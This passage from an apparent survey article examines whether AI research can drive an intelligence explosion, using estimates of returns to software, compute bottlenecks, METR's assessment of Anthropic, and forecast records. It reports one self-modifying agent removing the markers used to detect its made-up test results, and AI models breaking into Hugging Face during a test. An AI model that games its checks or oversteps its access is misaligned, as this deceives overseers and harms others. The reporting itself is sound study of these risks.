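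If data matter this much, AI researchers will have to find or create better training material as well as better algorithms. That could slow them down, because a company can get most of the gain from filtering out bad text only once. Cunningham and colleagues think the tasks and examples used in later stages of training may be easier to keep producing, and AI could help design them.

Another problem is that some methods work much better in large models. Suppose a new design cuts the computing power needed for a small training run by 10% and for a huge one by 75%. A company that discovers it and then builds much bigger computers will record a fourfold gain in efficiency, although part of that gain depended on the bigger computers. In an explosion driven by software alone, the hardware would hardly grow, so the company would get only the smaller gain.

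Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this inflates r but thinks the effect is small. His example uses invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To correct for scale, the company should test its 2026 methods with the 10²⁵ operations it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the real gain is 2.5-fold.

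Davidson expects the true correction to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for their computing power to grow between measurements. But the drop in his own illustration, from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, would lower r by about a quarter, enough to reduce Davidson and Houlden's central estimate from 1.2 to 0.9.

### Cleverer researchers instead of more of them

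The argument so far covers only the case where better software means more AI researchers of the same quality. Ho and Whitfill point out that most people mean something else by an intelligence explosion, since even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. Good, for example, imagined a machine that was a better designer than its makers. Improving the researchers' quality might help far more than adding to their number, which would make the feedback stronger, but quality might also be much harder to improve.

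Cunningham and colleagues include quality by following the feedback through three links. Research makes software more efficient, greater efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models do more research. The loop sustains itself if the strengths of the links multiply to more than 1. Their estimate for the first link is the r of about 1 from the table. To measure the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double the amount of research done, an increase of about 15% per point.

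The last link has the least evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a survey reported in 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the 15% threshold would require a gain of more than ninefold.

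On this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, while Naam put the shortfall at a factor of five to ten. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, which an average over the whole period would hide. If nearly all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain over those points would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the process was not sustaining itself over the period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the most recent models.

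There may also be short spurts of rapid progress that end when improvements reach a limit. Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part comes to need no computing power, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Anyone who measured r during such a spurt could mistake the spurt for the start of an explosion.

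### The part that thinking cannot speed up

Research also involves waiting for experiments to finish, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to it. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can go at most ten times as fast.

This changes the top row of the first table. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes ten months, including a month of experiments that can't be shortened. However fast the AI becomes, no doubling can take less than a month, so software never becomes infinitely efficient. The bottleneck would turn an explosion into exponential growth, but most people would find it hard to tell the difference, because doubling every month would make software 4,096 times as efficient in a year.

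The share of research tasks that only humans can do may shrink as technology improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect alongside a second one, that better technology gets more research out of each computer. If the human-only share falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to twentyfold. But the model leaves out limits on the computing power needed for experiments, the bottleneck that skeptics now emphasize most.

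Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports the skeptics on this point, even though AI already writes most of the company's code. Anthropic writes that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. Most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI can speed up the fixing, but scaling up still takes money.

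### Can researchers make up for missing computers?

Better researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments, because they could choose them more carefully or learn more from each one. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, so extra researchers are useless without more of it. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of computing power.

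The table shows how much research output would increase with a thousand times as many researchers and the same computing power. It assumes that computing initially accounts for two-thirds of research spending, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 170 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which row describes AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during that time, and the companies spent a larger share of their money on it, so they were probably using it to replace some of the work of researchers. The estimated elasticity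 was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments on the scale of the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

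The same data therefore put AI research in either the top or the bottom row of the table. In the top row, an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. In the bottom row, it could happen only if progress would speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They had only 27 observations and had to guess some of the wages. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. Any constant fraction would have given the same result. But the second version depends on how many full-sized experiments a company can run, and a constant fraction means that this number never changed. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If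 the experiments' share had been rising, the second version's result could be badly wrong.

In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but only the third of research that depends on them grows with the software. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective r to a third of its value, which would bring all their estimates below 1. The original r would then have to be above 3 for software alone to cause an intelligence explosion.

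### What Anthropic's models add

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' abilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

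These statements are compatible because training a model and finding out how to train it are separate uses of computers. If Anthropic could keep improving its models without much larger training runs, the gains probably did not depend heavily on scale, which supports Davidson. But a company may need an enormous number of experiments to find those gains, and Kaplan's remark suggests that Anthropic does. The evidence weakens the claim that progress would stop without bigger training runs, but leaves open whether it would stop without more computers for research.

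Outsiders' estimates of r are fragile because researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement is left after accounting for training compute. If they overestimate a model's training compute by a factor of three, they underestimate its algorithmic progress by the same factor.

### Computers already in place

A company whose AI learned to do research could start with many copies of it. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. If hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level AI will need the most expensive computers in the world, so there will be few copies, and their number will grow only as chips become cheaper. But if software is the last thing missing, chips will keep improving while programmers look for it, so there will be enough computing power to run many copies once they find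 it. Muehlhauser later described this as a hardware overhang. The longer the search for the software takes, the more sudden the change will be when it arrives.

Modern AI also has an overhang, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, and one copy working at a human pace needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the model could then run about 116,000 copies. The company would also need those computers for customers and experiments, but it could choose to have the copies do research.

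A sudden increase of this kind can matter even if r is below 1. In the bottom row of the first table, r is 0.5. If human researchers were doubling the efficiency of software every year, and AI then took over and multiplied the research effort by a thousand, software would become about 700 times as efficient in the first year. That is more than nine doublings, or nine years of progress at the old rate. In the second year efficiency would only double, and progress would keep slowing after that. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, which gives the same r, efficiency would still double about seven times in the first year.

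r determines whether an acceleration can keep itself going, but a large jump could come from the overhang alone, so both matter to the speed of a takeoff. The calculation assumes that a thousand times as many researchers can find enough to do with the computers they have. If the need for experiments tightly limits research, most of the jump disappears too. Ho and Whitfill make a similar criticism of the basic model, in which an infinite number of researchers would finish all of AI research immediately, without waiting for any experiments.

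### Signs in the wider economy

Companies could overcome a shortage of computers by building more. Better AI earns them more money, which they can spend on chips to help make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of such loops adds to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the spending loop 0.4, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 could. An estimate of r below 1 is therefore evidence against an explosion driven by software alone, but not against one that also involves the economy.

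This wider loop would be slower because people have to build factories, power stations and data centers, and opponents can block construction. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers dropped projects worth $85 billion.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a process in national statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, describes two ways in which computers could make the whole economy grow faster and faster. On the demand side, people could spend a growing share of their money on the fastest-improving products. Suppose computing grows 50% a year, everything else grows 2%, and computing makes up 1% of spending. The economy then grows about 2.5% a year. Growth speeds up only if computing's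 share of spending rises, and that share shrinks if prices fall faster than the quantity people buy increases.

On the supply side, machines could replace workers so easily that the economy could grow without more people. In that case, capital's share of national income would rise toward 100%, investment would rise relative to output, and productivity growth would speed up. Nordhaus found no sign of a singularity in most of his tests. Capital's share had been rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that the turning point would be about a century away.

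Nordhaus's data end before AI could do much research. More recent surveys show little effect on most businesses. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But Nordhaus's tests would probably be late to detect an explosion that began inside an AI company, because software could improve rapidly at the tasks involved in AI research while national statistics hardly changed. His results are therefore better evidence about the feedback loop through the economy than about the one through software.

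### Measurements that would decide the matter

AI companies have much of the missing information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

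The companies have begun to publish some figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI has published how well thirteen of its models predict text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that these results had improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. But r is a ratio that also depends on how fast research effort grew. If OpenAI's research effort grew correspondingly faster, the returns to research may not have changed.

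Several further measurements would narrow the range considerably:

- **Efficiency at a fixed scale.** If companies tested each year's methods with the previous year's computing power, as Davidson suggests, they could separate better software from bigger computers.
- **Research spending.** Yearly figures for staff, experiments and the cost of running AI researchers would show how fast effort is growing. Outsiders have almost no data on the last of these.
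- **The value of a better model.** A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much research they finished. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a gain of more than 15% per point on the capabilities index would mean that the process could sustain itself.
- **Randomly assigned computing power.** Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different budgets and seeing how much they discover. If teams with small budgets found methods that also worked in large models, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than the pessimists think.

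The last experiment is expensive because only a full-sized training run can show whether a method works at full size. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, software could improve quickly on the computers companies already own. If it would achieve almost nothing, AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

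## What happened when AI began to do AI research

Until 2025, the argument over self-improvement relied on chess programs, chips and economic models, because no AI could do much AI research. Since then, companies have given AI systems a growing share of that research, and some companies have published figures on the results.

### A program that rewrote itself

The most literal example of self-improvement is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built in 2025. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving the change useful, but the newer machine relied on trial and error. It began as a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. In each round, an agent used records of its failures to change its own code. The researchers' software then tested the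 new version on programming problems and kept it if it still worked. Later rounds could start from any version that had been kept.

Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the best agent solved on SWE-bench, a standard set of bug reports from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Progress was slower when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, as Good's argument requires. But the language model inside the agents never changed, and they only got better at using it, for example by editing files more precisely or by making several attempts and choosing the best. Gains of that kind run out, and to go further a system has to produce better models, which takes the staff, data and computers of a large company.

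The machine also cheated. The researchers wanted an agent that would stop making up results for tests it had not run, but one version removed the markers they used to detect the made-up results.

### Inside Anthropic

The fullest account of AI doing AI research inside a large company is *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the new Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

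Anthropic said that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in the company's February risk report as weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's own randomized trial in early 2025 had shown how unreliable such answers can be. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were free to use AI tools on projects they knew well, but afterward they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

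Tests with a fixed goal are more reliable. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is fair, though, because they all started from the same code.

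Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak model's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in a week, and the agents closed 97%.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, far longer than the people did, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search well once somebody has defined success, but weaker evidence that they can find methods a company would use.

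### Longer tasks and better experiments

METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks a year after that. METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic says that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure, although METR has added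 much longer tasks.

A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would higher spending or a better training method found by people. The trend also depends on which models are chosen. Among the three Claude models, the time horizon grew more than twentyfold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so on those examples alone progress was slowing.

Researchers also have to decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia chip and reports the results. The first model then designs another experiment, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems from AI research, such as choosing text to train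 a model on. For comparison, 24 experts attempted them under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best of the twenty models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every fourteen months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

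The same experiments show no acceleration in the final scores, which doubled relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months throughout the period. The newest models reach the experts' level much sooner, but then don't get correspondingly further. This could happen if each further gain takes far more computing than the last, which is the problem skeptics expect self-improving AI to face. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, and much research has neither.

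### Choosing what to work on

People chose the problems in TasteVal, and models are worse at choosing problems. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

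Other tests had similar results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the standard answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

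Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgment has improved. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The sample consists of human mistakes, so these figures do not mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

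Claude has nevertheless taken over more of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure had been below 1% in February, and people still supervised the work in August (Basu, 2026, *AI's great divergence*). That is a very fast change, but a quarter of the tasks may not produce a quarter of the progress, since companies are likely to hand over the easier tasks first.

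Anthropic estimates that setting the direction of research is less than a tenth of the work, so research could become more than ten times as fast even if people can't do that part any faster. People can therefore keep choosing the problems during a very large acceleration, although their pace would eventually limit it.

### More code than progress

A more immediate problem is that AI can increase activity much more than it increases progress. On GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, people and their AI agents recorded about one billion changes in 2025. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

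The extra code isn't necessarily bad. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But the number of changes is a poor measure of finished work. If a firm told its programmers to double that number, they could do it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

At Anthropic, reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck, because Claude produced changes faster than engineers could check them. The company added an automated reviewer. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs that had caused past failures on the Claude website. Staff also had far more new ideas and tools than they could follow up.

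Some of the additional output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to do them, so they did not bring its next model four years closer.

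The size of the gains at Anthropic depends on the measure. Its engineers merge eight times as much code, and its researchers believe they get about four times as much done, but METR estimates that the models are improving only twice as fast.

### A speedup or a loop

AI can make research faster without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on a test in one year and 20 in the next, because its researchers have started using AI. If the AI gives the researchers a fixed amount of help, the models will gain another 20 points in the third year. If each better model helps the researchers more than the last, the models might instead gain 40 points in the third year and 80 in the fourth, even though the first two years were the same.

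METR's assessment of Anthropic mostly compares two such periods. The twofold figure compares the models' progress between October 2025 and October 2026 with their earlier progress, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

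METR is a fairly independent evaluator. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. Over about eleven weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR's figure is also close to Anthropic's own. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read the confidential version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought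 it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a one-time speedup, with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. But a fixed amount of help from AI would also produce a faster trend that continues at the same speed, at least if research were not getting harder.

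Research probably is getting harder, and this is the basis of an indirect argument that the loop has started. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that:

1. Models improve through better software and larger training runs, and AI has sped up only the software. If software used to provide half of the progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If it provided two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast.
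2. Better software requires both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving software three times as fast with the same computers takes nine times as much work from researchers. Improving it twice as fast takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the doubled pace.

Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. If she is right, better models have been adding to the research effort all year, as they would in a feedback loop, but so far this may only have kept progress at its new pace.

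Her figure depends heavily on the second step. If researchers account for only a third of progress in software, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate of OpenAI's spending suggests, tripling the pace of progress would take 27 times as much work from them, which is hard to believe. Either researchers matter more than their share of spending implies, or the pace has less than doubled. Her figure agrees with the staff's own estimates, but this is only mildly reassuring, given how badly programmers judged themselves in METR's trial.

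Direct evidence of a loop would be a pace that kept rising for at least three periods in a row, on the same tests and with the same amount of training compute. Research spending would also have to grow no faster than before, since more spending can speed up research too. Basu reports that METR saw confidential evidence that the acceleration may be increasing, and that METR found no clear obstacle to another year at the present pace. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it.

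OpenAI has also reported a speedup. In November 2026 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which it compares to giving every researcher another highly capable engineer. It also says its models helped the chip company AMD make a year's progress in chip design in less than five months. Better chips could eventually speed up AI research again, as Kurzweil expected, but only after factories have made them.

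### Claims that the singularity has begun

By then several technology executives had announced that the singularity was already here. Elon Musk said so in January 2026 and again in July, without explaining what he meant. Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

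ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the term as the point where technology can improve itself, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but it quotes no definition from Altman. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is a better guide to what he means. In it, he expected a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine. Although he wrote of event horizons and takeoff, the process he described is closest to accelerating change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out a weakness of this version, which is that any new ability can count as further proof that the transformation has begun.

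Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. They admitted that the term was fuzzy, and like Altman, they seem to mean accelerating change. Their evidence comes from business. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, and that new customers were earning 50% more than the previous year's had at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data in which the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had hardly changed. These figures suggest that AI has made it much easier to start a business alone, but they are not evidence about whether machines are improving machines.

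Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most carefully argued claim in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He quoted Vinge's prediction that greater-than-human minds would create still more intelligent ones in ever less time, which describes a runaway. But most of his examples were about faster science: proofs of long-standing mathematical problems, new drug candidates, viruses designed from scratch and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He therefore also meant accelerating change, driven by the cause Vinge gave. Although he called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon," he told economists and bankers what to expect and how to prepare, which assumes that people can see at least partly past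 the singularity.

The best evidence for Clark's version comes from mathematics, where people are struggling to keep up. In October OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. But mathematics may be a poor guide to the rest of science, because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug still has to be tested in patients.

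Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity." The phrase suggests a process that has begun but is mostly still ahead. This fits accelerating change better than a sudden explosion, though he could also have meant the period leading up to one.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman, arguing that in a singularity AI would escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Those facts are a good reason not to treat the break-in as proof of a singularity. But Jackson's test is stricter than any of the three usual meanings, since an intelligence explosion could happen among machines that never chose their own goals, as Drexler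 argued.

Altman and Clark also have an interest in the matter, because both help run companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress. Anthropic first sold shares to the public a month after Clark's lecture. Clark acknowledged that he both narrates these events and helps cause them. He also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, which stated in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. His claim in October that the singularity had begun does not contradict this, because the singularity he described does not require AI to build its own successors.

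## How the forecasts have fared

Several of the people who shaped this debate put dates on their expectations, and some of those dates have now passed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Subject | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain between about 1972 and 1989 | Intelligence | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science in 1978 | Intelligence | Failed |
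| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine before 2000, "more probable than not" | Intelligence | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer as powerful as the brain by 2010 | Hardware | Came true early |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Intelligence | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Intelligence | Open |
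| Moravec, late 1990s | Robots as intelligent as people by 2040 | Intelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The brain's computing power for $1,000 around 2023 | Hardware | Missed by a factor of about 50 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI that passes for human by 2029 | Intelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Intelligence | Open |

All four forecasts of machine intelligence in the table whose dates have passed were too early. The sample is small, since they came from only two men, and Good claimed only that his 1965 date was more likely than not. But Alan Turing was also too early in expecting machines to fool 30% of judges by 2000.

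Moravec's hardware forecast did much better. He put the brain's power at ten trillion calculations per second, and a Japanese supercomputer passed that in 2002. He later raised his estimate tenfold, and a machine passed the new figure in 2005. Yet in 2010 no program had anything like human abilities. Vinge had allowed for such a delay in *Technological singularity*, which is partly why his forecast, with its outer limit of 2030, could still prove right. Kurzweil's record may end up the opposite of Moravec's, since an AI could reach the human level by 2029 even though computing power became cheaper more slowly than he projected and brain scanning contributed little.

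Good's best forecast, made in 1962, had no date. He wrote that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if machine translation became nearly perfect, because both require a deep grasp of meaning. Language models brought both abilities at about the same time, some sixty years later.

### Twenty years away

The Singularity Institute and FHI also studied how people make such predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 257 predictions, going back to 1950, that two of the Institute's researchers had collected. Ninety-five gave a date for AI at roughly the human level, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one. Some people had dated only a superintelligence or something slightly below human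 level, and he used those dates unchanged.

The forecasts varied widely, and those of experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. One explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a predictor's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check the prediction during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

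Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' forecasts were no better than anyone else's. They found this unsurprising, because people become good at judgments when they get quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. They also argued that people can estimate how long a known amount of work will take, but not how long it will take to reach an insight, such as the one needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

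The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The published spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

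Armstrong then broke down the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts (2015) had cleaned up the same data and found that, for predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 people, and no one can tell which was more accurate until human-level AI arrives.

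The clustering remained after the correction, with 36% of all predictions still for 10 to 25 years ahead. Another of the original findings, that the 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest, is weaker than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala thought the resemblance ominous, but only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed by then, which excluded nearly all long-range forecasts from the group.

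People who volunteer a prediction may have unusual opinions. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and in about half the cases the surveys gave later dates, often by a decade or so. A poll from the early 1970s, when Good's dates were still in the future, supports this. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how long machines would take to reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than fifty years, which was correct.

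### What AI researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the survey that FHI carried out in 2012 and 2013 for Bostrom's book. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human," and avoided terms such as "singularity" that might put people off. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

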